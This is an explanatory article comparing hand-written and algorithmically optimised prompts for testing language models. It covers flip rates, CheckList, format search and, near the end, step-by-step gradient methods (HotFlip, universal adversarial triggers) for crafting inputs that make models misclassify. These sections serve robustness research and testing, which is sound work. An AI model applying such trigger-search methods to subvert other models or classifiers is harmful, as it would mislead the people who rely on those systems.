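# Hand-written and automatically optimised prompts for finding weaknesses in language models

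## What a prompt-induced failure is and how it is counted

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment (*token*) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model writes whole answers by repeating this step. People use the same model to sort complaints, mark essays or answer medical questions by describing the task in ordinary language. The exact wording can matter a good deal. A model may label a film review favourable under one wording of the question and unfavourable under another, even though a human reader would take both to ask the same thing.

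Testers look for weaknesses by changing the wording of a prompt, holding the task fixed, and watching whether the output changes when it should not. Some write the wordings by hand, while others use an algorithm to search for them. A fair number of researchers suspect that many of the failures found in either way come from the test and not from the model. To tell which is the source, one needs to know exactly what the testers count as a failure.

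### Prompt, template and label word

Take sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a review is positive or negative. The review is the item. The *prompt* is the text that the model receives around the item, including the instruction, the format and any worked examples. A *template* is a prompt with a slot in it, so that a single wording can serve for thousands of reviews. A *label word* is the word or letter whose probability the tester reads as the model's vote for a class. One of the templates in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), borrowed from earlier work, puts "It was" and a blank after each film review; words such as "great" and "terrible" then compete for the blank. (Usage varies. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) applies the word "prompt" to a template together with its label words.)

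Suppose a tester gives a model an invented review, "The plot is thin, but I did not want it to end." Under the "It was" template, the model gives "great" a probability of 0.06 and "terrible" 0.04, with the rest spread over other words, so the tester records a positive label. The tester then asks whether the sentiment of the text is positive or negative, and the model gives "negative" 0.55 and "positive" 0.40. A change of label when the review and the task stay the same is a *flip*. The label words changed along with the question, so even this simple example does not show which change caused the flip.

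In practice, an even smaller change to the prompt can flip a model's answer. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sort questions by the kind of thing being asked about. Adding an article ("a", "an" or "the") to the definition of one class changed the model's label for a question.

### From writing by hand to searching by machine

A *hand-written prompt* is one whose wording a person chose. An *optimised prompt* is one whose wording an algorithm chose because it raised or lowered a measured score. Prompts can also fall on a scale between the two.

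The simplest method is to type a question in several ways and read the answers. A person can also write a few templates and run a whole dataset through each. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with twelve templates in four styles, such as a plain request, a role for the model to play and an emotional appeal. Machine paraphrasing allows far more prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) used language models to reword each of 11,469 quiz questions nine times.

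Unlike paraphrasing, some methods use the score to choose the wording. In a search over formats, people list the permitted choices of separator, spacing and capital letters, and an algorithm looks for the combinations on which a model does best and worst. In token search, the algorithm can replace any token with any other and keep whatever moves the score, so the result need not be readable. A short sequence found this way that changes the output on many different inputs is called a *trigger*. An algorithm can also work on vectors instead of words. A model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the algorithm adjusts those vectors directly until the score moves, so a learned vector need not correspond to any word.

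Machine paraphrases are hard to classify in this scheme because a machine writes them but does not optimise them towards a target. If a tester generates thirty and reports only the one with the worst result, however, the selection is a small search. The same is true when a person tries forty wordings by hand and publishes the one that made the model fail.

### Flips and lost accuracy

Write f(x, p) for the label that a model outputs for item x under prompt p. The *flip rate* between prompts p and p′ is the share of items whose label differs between them:

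flip rate = (number of items with f(x, p) ≠ f(x, p′)) / (number of items)

The flip rate formula does not use correct answers, so a tester can compute it on unlabelled data, but it does not measure whether the model got better or worse. The change in accuracy does, but it is a net figure in which gains cancel losses.

Suppose a model labels 100 items and gets 70 right. The tester changes the prompt. Twelve items go from right to wrong, nine go from wrong to right, and two go from one wrong label to another. The flip rate, which is the share of items whose label changed, is (12 + 9 + 2) / 100 = 23%. The model now gets 70 − 12 + 9 = 67 items right, so accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points. Someone who looks only at accuracy would see a small loss and miss that nearly a quarter of the labels changed.

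With only two classes, every changed label goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If F is the flip rate and L is the loss of accuracy, then a share (F + L)/2 of the items went from right to wrong and (F − L)/2 went from wrong to right. With three or more classes, a wrong label can also change to another wrong label, so finding these shares requires the actual counts.

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, gave four small models 300 items: 100 biomedical research questions, 100 clinical exam questions, and 100 tweets to sort by their stance on COVID-19 vaccines. They then put a false health claim, with a disclaimer attached, in front of each item. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed 58 or 59 labels (about 19.5%), but Qwen2.5-7B had a net loss of 18 correct answers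 (6.0 points of accuracy) and GPT-4.1-Nano had a net loss of 24 (8.0 points).

Zhao and Yang's explanation is that GPT-4.1-Nano more often changed a correct label to a wrong one, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched between wrong labels. They may be right, but they do not tabulate these changes, and the totals are equally consistent with Qwen2.5-7B having corrected more of its earlier mistakes. The gap is also only six items in 300. The test measures more than the effect of wording, because a false claim adds content even though the correct answer stays the same. In one case, three of the models changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe". When Zhao and Yang only replaced medical terms with everyday ones, the four models lost an average of 1.4 points, compared with 7.2 with the false claims.

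The two measures differ more under milder edits. Tran (2026) previews some results from a larger study in *perturber*, which describes a tool that applies one small edit at a time. One edit, which swaps easily confused words, left accuracy almost unchanged on every model but changed around fifty answers on each. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar result for four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing caused no detectable loss of accuracy in any of them, but it changed between 8 and 23% of the answers.

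Removing flips does not necessarily make a model more accurate either. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes extra training for a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. After this training, flips fell from 23 to 7 on 158 questions, while correct answers went from 133 to 130, a difference well within chance.

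The term "flip rate" does not always mean the same thing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses "prediction flip rate" for two conditional probabilities, both measured when the majority vote over several paraphrases replaces the answer to the original question. One is how often a right answer turns wrong, and the other is how often a wrong answer turns right. If the new prompt in the worked example stood in for that vote, the two rates would be 17% (12 out of 70) and 30% (9 out of 30), rather than 23%.

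### Two opposite failures

A program that answers "positive" to every input has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate is a good sign only if the model also changes its answer when it should.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a classifier err. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) formally defined a neglected case, in which the true class changes but the classifier's output does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance as complementary failures. Both concepts also apply to prompts. A model is too sensitive if it changes its label for the invented review because the question's word order has changed. It is too invariant if it still answers "positive" after somebody deletes the "not", so that the reviewer did want the film to end.

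*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for rigidity in programming. It gave them 50 problems from a coding-practice site with single pivotal words swapped, for instance "max" for "min". Only 54% of the resulting programs failed the tests for the original problem, which the study counted as reacting to the change. Some of these programs may simply have been broken, since the models had already failed 8 to 15% of the unaltered problems, so the share written for the new task was probably lower still. When 90% of the words in the problem were removed, the models still passed the original tests about 85% of the time, largely because the function's name revealed the task. Replacing that name with a neutral one lowered the median pass rate to 65%. An answer can therefore stay the same because the model recognised a familiar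 problem, not because it read the prompt well.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* reports a similar, older result. When models were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they learned practically as well with an irrelevant sentence in the template as with a proper instruction. These were 2021 models, which predate today's heavy training in following instructions.

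A single test can check whether a model keeps its answer when only the wording changes and whether it changes its answer when the meaning does. *FormInv* (2026) rewords mathematical theorems and also pairs each of 50 theorems with a false version, made by one subtle edit such as dropping a hypothesis, so that a model inclined to say "true" doesn't get mistaken for a consistent one. On the reworded theorems, Anthropic's Claude Haiku was 86% accurate, but its answer depended on the phrasing for half of the theorems it appeared to know.

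### Measures over many prompts

A flip rate compares two prompts, and most studies use more than two. *Spread* is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy over a set of prompts. *Worst-prompt accuracy* is the lowest of those accuracies. *Rank correlation* measures how closely the ranking of several models under one prompt matches their ranking under another, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

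In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 with four plain sentiment templates, all using the labels "positive" and "negative". On sentences from film reviews, the larger model scored 79.2, 85.3, 81.5 and 87.8%, a spread of 8.6 points with a worst-prompt accuracy of 79.2%. On 6,347 tweets, the smaller model scored about a point higher under two of the templates and the larger about a point higher under the other two, so in a test with only one template, the choice of template would have determined which model looked better.

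Adding prompts to the set can only widen the spread and lower worst-prompt accuracy, so a spread over four templates is not comparable with a spread over five hundred. An algorithm that searches for bad prompts will nearly always produce the larger spread.

Several groups have proposed indices that score each item separately and then average the scores. Their values differ more than their descriptions suggest. Suppose a model classifies one positive review under thirty wordings of the question, answering "positive" to 27 and "negative" to 3. One measure in *Same Question, Different Answers* records only whether at least two different labels appear. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses the share of wordings that yield the most common answer. Zhuo and colleagues average the difference in correctness over every pair of wordings. Errica and colleagues average the model's predictions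 over the wordings and compute the entropy of the result, scaled so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means an even split over all classes.

| Measure | Quantity for one item | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | at least two labels appear | yes |
| *Hallucinations Live in Variance* | share giving the commonest answer | 0.90 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | average difference in correctness over pairs | 0.19 |
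| Errica and colleagues | scaled entropy of the labels | 0.47 |

The index of Zhuo and colleagues is based on correctness, so it misses changes from one wrong label to another. In the earlier example of 100 items, it would be 21%, not 23%. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object to such measures because a model that repeats the same wrong answer under every prompt is steadier than one that gives a new wrong answer each time, yet both have the same accuracy. Their index uses probabilities instead of labels. For each pair of prompts, it takes the model's response to one prompt and measures how much the log-probability of that response changes under the other. It divides the change by the length of the response and averages over all pairs. If "positive" has a probability of 0.9 under one prompt and 0.5 under the other, the change is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, even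 if the model answers "positive" both times. The index therefore registers instability before any label changes, and it also works for long written answers, where "the same label" means little. However, the tester needs access to the model's probabilities.

### Model, prompt or scoring

None of these numbers shows what caused a flip. The model may treat two equivalent requests differently, the new prompt may ask for something slightly different or leave the task unclear, or the scoring method may misclassify an acceptable answer. Output can change even when the model and text are both fixed. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) lists batch size, device and numerical precision among the settings that may matter. Much of the argument over prompt-induced failures is about how to divide the flips among the model, the prompt and the scoring.

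Those who blame the model can cite flips like the twelve that Tran prints. In each, a correct answer became wrong when only the question changed, by as little as a doubled space or a typing error. The answer options stayed identical byte for byte, and a separate language model judged the two versions equal in meaning. These examples were selected, so they show that such flips exist but not how common they are. Romanou and colleagues, whom Tran cites, attribute up to half of the variance in a model's measured performance to phrasing.

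A flip from Razavi and colleagues looks more like it was caused by the prompt. The original question asks for the city where the Blue and White Niles meet (Khartoum), and the paraphrase asks for the "geographical location" where they meet. Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the original correctly and the paraphrase incorrectly. But "geographical location" could also refer to the confluence itself or to Sudan, so a person might well have answered the paraphrase differently too. How often an edit changes a question's meaning depends on the kind of edit. In Tran's checks, the judging model rated the meaning as unchanged in every case for formatting changes, but in only 74% of cases for changes to words.

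Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same ten minimal sentiment prompts in two ways. Average accuracy was 69.2% when they compared the probabilities of the label words, but about 4% when they let the model write and searched its text for a label. These prompts never mentioned the labels, so the model mostly wrote something else, such as more about the film. With ten prompts that stated the task and the permitted labels, accuracy rose to 85.4% by the first method and 72.7% by the second.

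## The case for prompts written by people

Anyone who reads the ten minimal prompts in that last comparison can see what they leave out. People who favour hand-written prompts value this transparency. A tester who chose the wording knows what the prompt is meant to test, can state the right answer in advance, and has some idea whether a real user would type it.

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested whether grammar affects accuracy. They wrote 550 prompts by hand so that they could control sentence structure, in parallel sets that differ in one property at a time, such as tense, mood, modal verb or choice of synonym. OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, labelled 80.8% of film-review sentences correctly with prompts that said "movie review" and 64.3% with prompts that said "movie commentary". Since nothing else in the prompts changed, the gap must come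 from that word. An algorithm that can replace any token would rarely produce prompts that allow such a controlled comparison.

The parallel sets also let them test the common guess that models do best with plain phrasing that resembles their training text. Neither prompt length nor word frequency explained accuracy, and rare synonyms often beat common ones. A version of OPT-30B trained further to follow instructions scored 92.2% with "review" and 93.0% with "commentary". The choice hardly mattered there, but "commentary" was 4 points ahead on a second set of film reviews.

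Changing a prompt in a controlled way can make its wording unnatural. Swapping only the modal verb produces "May you find this movie review positive?", which an English speaker would take as a wish. OPT-30B was 16 points more accurate with the "may" prompts than with the "might" prompts, but hardly anyone would type either to get a review labelled.

### Behavioural testing

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for writing test items. It is based on behavioural testing in software engineering, which checks a program's outputs against its inputs without examining its internal workings. The sentiment systems of the time took no instructions, so testers varied the item itself. Testers using CheckList first list capabilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, recognising names or following the order of events, and then write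 up to three types of test for each.

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple items with known labels. A program can fill in the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" to produce hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food", all labelled negative.

In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that should not affect the label. For example, the tester replaces "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet telling an airline that the writer misses a certain flight "in San Jose". The system fails if its label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.

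In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change to the input whose effect they can predict. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The system fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

Like the flip rate, invariance and directional tests need no correct labels, which saves the work of labelling examples. But the tester needs a minimum functionality test, or a stricter directional test in which the label has to change, to catch a program that always answers "positive". Ribeiro and colleagues wrote some of these stricter tests for a different task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. For example, if "England" is changed to "Turkey" in only one of two duplicate questions about population, the questions are no longer duplicates.

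In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial sentiment services and on BERT and RoBERTa, two research models trained on film reviews. The table shows the percentage of items each system failed.

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: negated negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
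| Functionality: negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Invariance: another place name | San Jose becomes Denver | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These systems are long out of date, and the paper published only a selection of tests with high failure rates. The results still show that a good average score can hide a specific weakness. BERT was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed most of the test items with the negation at the end.

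An outsider can also spot a bad test because the items are readable. BERT failed 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." But BERT had learned only two labels, positive and negative, and the testers counted its answer as neutral when the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds. A failure on this test is therefore weak evidence that BERT misunderstood the sentence.

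Ribeiro and colleagues describe a session of about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service as evidence that the method finds problems that matter in practice. The team already had benchmarks and a history of customer complaints. It thought up roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. Some of its ideas came from how customers write, for instance "I wish it was good", which is negative but contains no negative word.

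### Rankings under many wordings

When a model takes instructions, testers can also vary how the instruction is worded. But most benchmarks use a single instruction template for each task and rank all models with it. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to the ranking when the template changes. Their study covers 39 tasks and 20 models. The main experiment used 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and included about 6.5 million combinations of model, template and item. They ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models.

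OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, rather than people, generated most of these templates from the benchmarks' original instructions. A member of the research group read every one and removed the faulty ones, about 10% in one benchmark and 16% in another. This left an average of 240 templates per task in the first benchmark and 175 in the second. The group then tested each template on 100 randomly chosen items.

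To measure how well the templates agreed about the models, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W. Suppose m templates each rank n models. Let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ the average of those sums. Then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

With two templates and three models, identical rankings give rank sums of 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If the second and third models swap places between templates, the sums are 2, 5 and 5, and W falls to 0.75. Opposite rankings give 4, 4 and 4, and W is 0.

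On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On fifteen harder reasoning tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Rankings may have been steadier on the harder tasks partly because those templates included an example of the expected answer format, though the study also tested fewer models on them. The model T0pp came first of eleven under one paraphrase and ninth under another, but this pair agreed least out of about 15,000 possible pairs among 175 paraphrases. With only 100 items per template, chance will also reorder models with similar scores. Chance is unlikely to explain all the reordering, though, because the differences between templates were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

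The remaining fourteen tasks come closer to a test of human wording. For each task, Mizrahi and colleagues took 7 to 12 templates that other researchers had written after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them. W ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, and the differences were significant on seven tasks. Rankings therefore depend on the wording even when people write it, but a benchmark with one template may still be of some use on some tasks.

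When Mizrahi and colleagues put the faulty paraphrases back in, the rankings of models by their best or average score hardly changed. This counts against the human side, because someone who only wants to rank models over hundreds of templates can apparently skip the human check. Anyone who wants to call a particular flip a failure still needs the check, because a single faulty paraphrase is enough to make that claim false.

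Which score to report depends on who writes the prompts. A company that builds one fixed template into its product can choose the best one, so the model's maximum accuracy across templates matters most. If users write their own prompts, the average is more informative. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct reached 74% with its best template but averaged 17%. For products between these two cases, Mizrahi and colleagues multiply the maximum by one minus the gap between maximum and average, which here gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

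### A grammar written by people and searched by a program

It is always arguable whether a paraphrase has changed a prompt's meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, avoided most of that argument by changing only the layout. Their method, FormatSpread, searches over formats, so it falls between writing prompts by hand and searching for them automatically.

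People first write a grammar that defines which formats count as equivalent. A basic field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. A format joins several fields with a space, a line break or another divider. For multiple-choice questions, the grammar also covers how to number the options (A, 1 or I) and how to punctuate the number (with brackets or a full stop, for example). People choose the permitted values based on human-written prompts. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so "Passage: … Answer: …" can become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but "Passage" cannot become "Text". If the options change from A and B to I and II, any mention of them in the instruction changes too.

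Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 runs of the model for a single task. Sclar and colleagues made do with 40,000 by treating the search as a *bandit problem*, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown odds. Their program uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution (a Beta distribution) over its true accuracy. At the start, it centres on the accuracy of the task's original format.
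2. Draw one random number from each distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
3. Run that format on 20 new items and update its distribution with the number of right and wrong answers.
4. Repeat until half the budget has gone, then spend the other half looking for the lowest accuracy in the same way.

The number drawn for a format with 16 right answers out of 20 is usually, but not always, higher than the number drawn for a format with 12, so a format that does badly at first by chance can still be tested again. With a budget of 51,200 runs, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the runs evenly among all formats came within 4 points.

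For most results, Sclar and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring, taking the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model Meta released in 2023, varied by up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats on the worst affected of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. This figure is often quoted but extreme; the median spread across models and tasks was 7.5 points over ten random formats per task.

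A wider search, over 320 formats, found larger gaps. The larger LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. The maximum came from task 214, which presents a title, four sentences and two choices. The model scored 92% with capitalised descriptors followed by colons, and 4% with lower-case descriptors and no colons. A model that was merely confused would normally guess and score about 50%, so with the second format this one seems to have picked the wrong choice almost every time.

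OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. Sclar and colleagues did not have full access to its probabilities, so they checked whether its written answer began with the correct option. On the open models, that stricter check raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, which helps explain why critics say that scoring inflates such spreads.

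The format also affected comparisons between models. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least 2 points under another.

Sclar and colleagues say that a user with no hostile intent might plausibly choose their formats. This is easier to accept for each element of a format than for every combination. Few people would number ten sentences with Roman numerals and put a closing bracket and a double colon after each, as one of the best formats for LLaMA-2-70B does.

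### Newer models and machine-made edits

All of these results come from models released by 2023. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They changed the vocabulary and sentence structure of the test items separately. To change vocabulary, they used a language model to replace words with synonyms. To change structure, they used a parser to find sentences that allowed a particular change, such as active to passive, and a language model to make that change while keeping the original words as far as possible.

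On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and changes of structure by 1.6. On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a passage, the losses were closer, at 3.4 and 2.7 points on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. On a set of clinical questions marked out of 50, the losses were 1.25 and 0.54 marks.

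Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an understanding of grammar, but one of their examples suggests another explanation, that the edits made some questions harder even for people. An MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The edited version offers "Ladder of necessities". The model that made the edits had instructions to keep technical terms, but it renamed a famous theory. A psychology student might well hesitate over the new options, which include "Anticipation-benefit" for "Expectancy-value". In SQuAD, by contrast, the instructions protected the exact words of the answer in the passage, and synonyms did little more harm than changes of structure.

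This doesn't explain the whole loss, and nobody can tell from the averages how many questions the edits spoiled. But it is a good argument for having a person choose the words, or at least read them, because somebody rewriting the Maslow question by hand would probably not have changed the name of the theory.

The study also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. This is partly because Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would give, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Size made less difference among stronger models. GPT-OSS-120b and the far smaller Qwen3-4B both lost 9.7 points.

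The rankings held up better than in Mizrahi and colleagues' study. On MMLU, the rank correlation after synonym substitution was 0.98, which means that only two or three of the 253 pairs among the 23 models changed order. The lowest correlation was 0.87, on both SQuAD and the clinical questions after changes of structure, which means that about sixteen pairs changed order. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because Kostić and colleagues made one edited version of each item and left the instructions alone, and their MMLU scores are based on nearly 16,000 questions instead of 100.

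### How much ground a person can cover

The obvious objection to hand-written prompts is that people write too few of them. In FormatSpread's data, going from ten random formats to twenty would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so a tester who tries three or four formats will often miss the worst one. Improving a format step by step doesn't help much either. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order.

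Testing more items doesn't make up for using few wordings either. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to be less sensitive to phrasing, Sadrieh (2026) found that a single template is rarely the best or the worst for every item. On average, 54% of the variability on individual items came from the combination of template and item. Someone who tests a thousand items under one wording therefore can't tell which of them the model would get right under another.

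People also tend to think of the same things. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked without help tested almost entirely for typing errors, vocabulary and synonyms, and found an average of 2.2 serious bugs each. Another six, who received a list of capabilities to consider, found 5.5. The last six had the list and software for filling in templates. The software raised the number of items in each test from about 5 to about 200, but this group found only slightly more bugs, 6.2.

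These are small groups, and the participants themselves rated how severe the bugs were, although a new rater reached nearly the same totals. Still, the pattern suggests that people most need a reminder of what to test, which a sheet of paper can provide. More wordings of the same idea added much less, though Ribeiro and colleagues note that some testers had the right idea, such as testing negation, but missed the bug because they tried too few sentences.

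Testers could also plausibly stop as soon as they find the failure they expected. The CheckList experiment cannot show whether they do, since everyone had the same two hours. A tester can reduce the risk by setting the number of prompts and the expected answers before seeing any output, and reporting all the results. This is easier with a dozen templates that a person can read than with a search that discards thousands of candidates.

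Defenders of hand-written tests do not claim that they cover every danger. Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly exclude worst-case security problems from the scope of CheckList. Prompts that resemble ordinary use are a poor sample of what a determined attacker might try, although people can also write hostile prompts, as they do in human red teaming.

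## The case for prompts found by optimisation

People who favour optimised prompts mainly care about the worst case. A model's average results on wordings that a tester chose show how it behaves on similar wordings, but they give little information about the most damaging prompt it would accept. An automated search can find inputs that nobody would think of writing.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of just five tokens, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. A single failing prompt proves that a failure exists, but if several hundred templates produce no failure, the model could still fail on other templates or items. Supporters of optimisation conclude that testers should look where failures are most likely instead of sampling evenly.

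Rare failures matter most in models that many people use. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a case, while a service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce about a hundred a day.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) grant that people have discovered many surprising behaviours by talking freely with models, but object that this is expensive and hard to scale.

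### Estimating the effect of a swap

Trying every possible change would take too long, so a program needs a quick way to guess which changes are worth trying. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) borrowed one from model training. They tested it on a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four classes: world, sport, business, and science and technology.

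The method relies on the *loss*, a number that is low when the model gives a particular label a high probability. It is usually −ln p, where p is that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. HotFlip looks for character swaps that raise the loss on the correct label.

A text of 200 characters in a 70-character alphabet allows 13,800 single-character swaps, and testing them all would take 13,800 runs of the model. HotFlip instead computes the *gradient* of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each number in the model's input changed slightly. It can estimate the effect of every swap from one run of the model and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients during training). To combine several swaps, the program keeps the ten most promising sequences of edits at each step and extends each of them.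 The method requires *white-box* access, meaning access to the model's internal workings.

By changing up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip made the classifier assign a probability of at least 0.9 to a wrong label on more than 90% of the articles. A program that tried random character changes succeeded less often. In one published example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label for an article about Soweto's birthday from "world", with 57% probability, to "science and technology", with 95% probability.

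Ebrahimi and colleagues also checked whether people could still classify the altered articles. At least three online workers labelled each of 600 articles. HotFlip had altered half of them, and the classifier misclassified all of the altered ones. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions, so changes in meaning can explain very few of the classifier's failures.

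The search found far fewer failures when it had to swap whole words. Swapping "good" for "bad" in a film review changes the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech. Under these and a few other rules, one or two swaps changed the model's label for 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. One of the published swaps still replaced "exudes" with "infuses", which does not fit the sentence. The result shows that the number of failures a search finds depends heavily on what the search may change. It does not prove that the word-based model was robust, because the rules were strict and the number of swaps was small.

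Developers can also use the failures to improve a model. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the news classifier on articles that HotFlip had altered, HotFlip's success rate fell from 98.2% to 69.3%, and the classifier's error rate on ordinary articles fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on randomly altered articles lowered HotFlip's success rate only to 95.6%. This supports the claim that the worst cases are more useful than a random sample, although HotFlip still fooled the retrained model most of the time.

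### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip makes a different edit for each article. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted it to find a single trigger that works on many inputs. If x is an input, t the trigger placed in front of it, f the model and ỹ a wrong label that the tester has picked, the program looks for the trigger that minimises

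average over x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where L is the loss. HotFlip raises the loss on the right label, whereas this search lowers the loss towards one particular wrong label. To make a model label positive film reviews as negative, the program works as follows:

1. Put a filler trigger, such as "the the the", in front of every review in a batch of positive reviews.
2. Compute the loss towards "negative" for each review, and average its gradient over the batch for each position in the trigger.
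3. Score every token in the vocabulary as a replacement, using (e_new − e_old)·gradient, where e_old and e_new are the vectors of the old and new tokens.
4. Run the model with the best-scoring candidates, keep the triggers with the lowest actual loss, and repeat with another batch.

The dot in the third step means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Real token vectors contain many numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a batch has two reviews, whose gradients at one position are (1.0, −0.5) and (0.0, −1.5). Their average is (0.5, −1.0). The old token has the vector (1, 0), and there are three candidates to replace it.

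| Candidate | Difference from old token | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1.0 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +0.5 |

The lowest score is best, and (0, 1) has it, but the score is only an estimate. It assumes that the gradient, which is the slope at the old token, stays the same all the way to the new one. This is reasonable for a tiny step, but replacing a token is a large one. If the current loss is 1.2, the estimated loss for (0, 1) is −0.3, which is impossible because −ln p cannot be negative. The program therefore has to run the model with the leading candidates to find their actual losses. If these were 0.9 for (0, 1) and 0.5 for (1, 1), it would keep (1, 1).

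Wallace and colleagues banned words that express sentiment, since a trigger such as "amazing" would make a negative review look positive in an uninteresting way. The program returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the start of positive reviews reduced a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

The largest drop in accuracy was on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues attacked three models that correctly classified 89 to 91% of the pairs where the second sentence follows. When they put "nobody" in front of that sentence, accuracy on these pairs fell to between 0.03 and 0.5%. They had found this trigger on separate data, using only two of the three models, so its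 effect was not just a result of fitting it to the test pairs.

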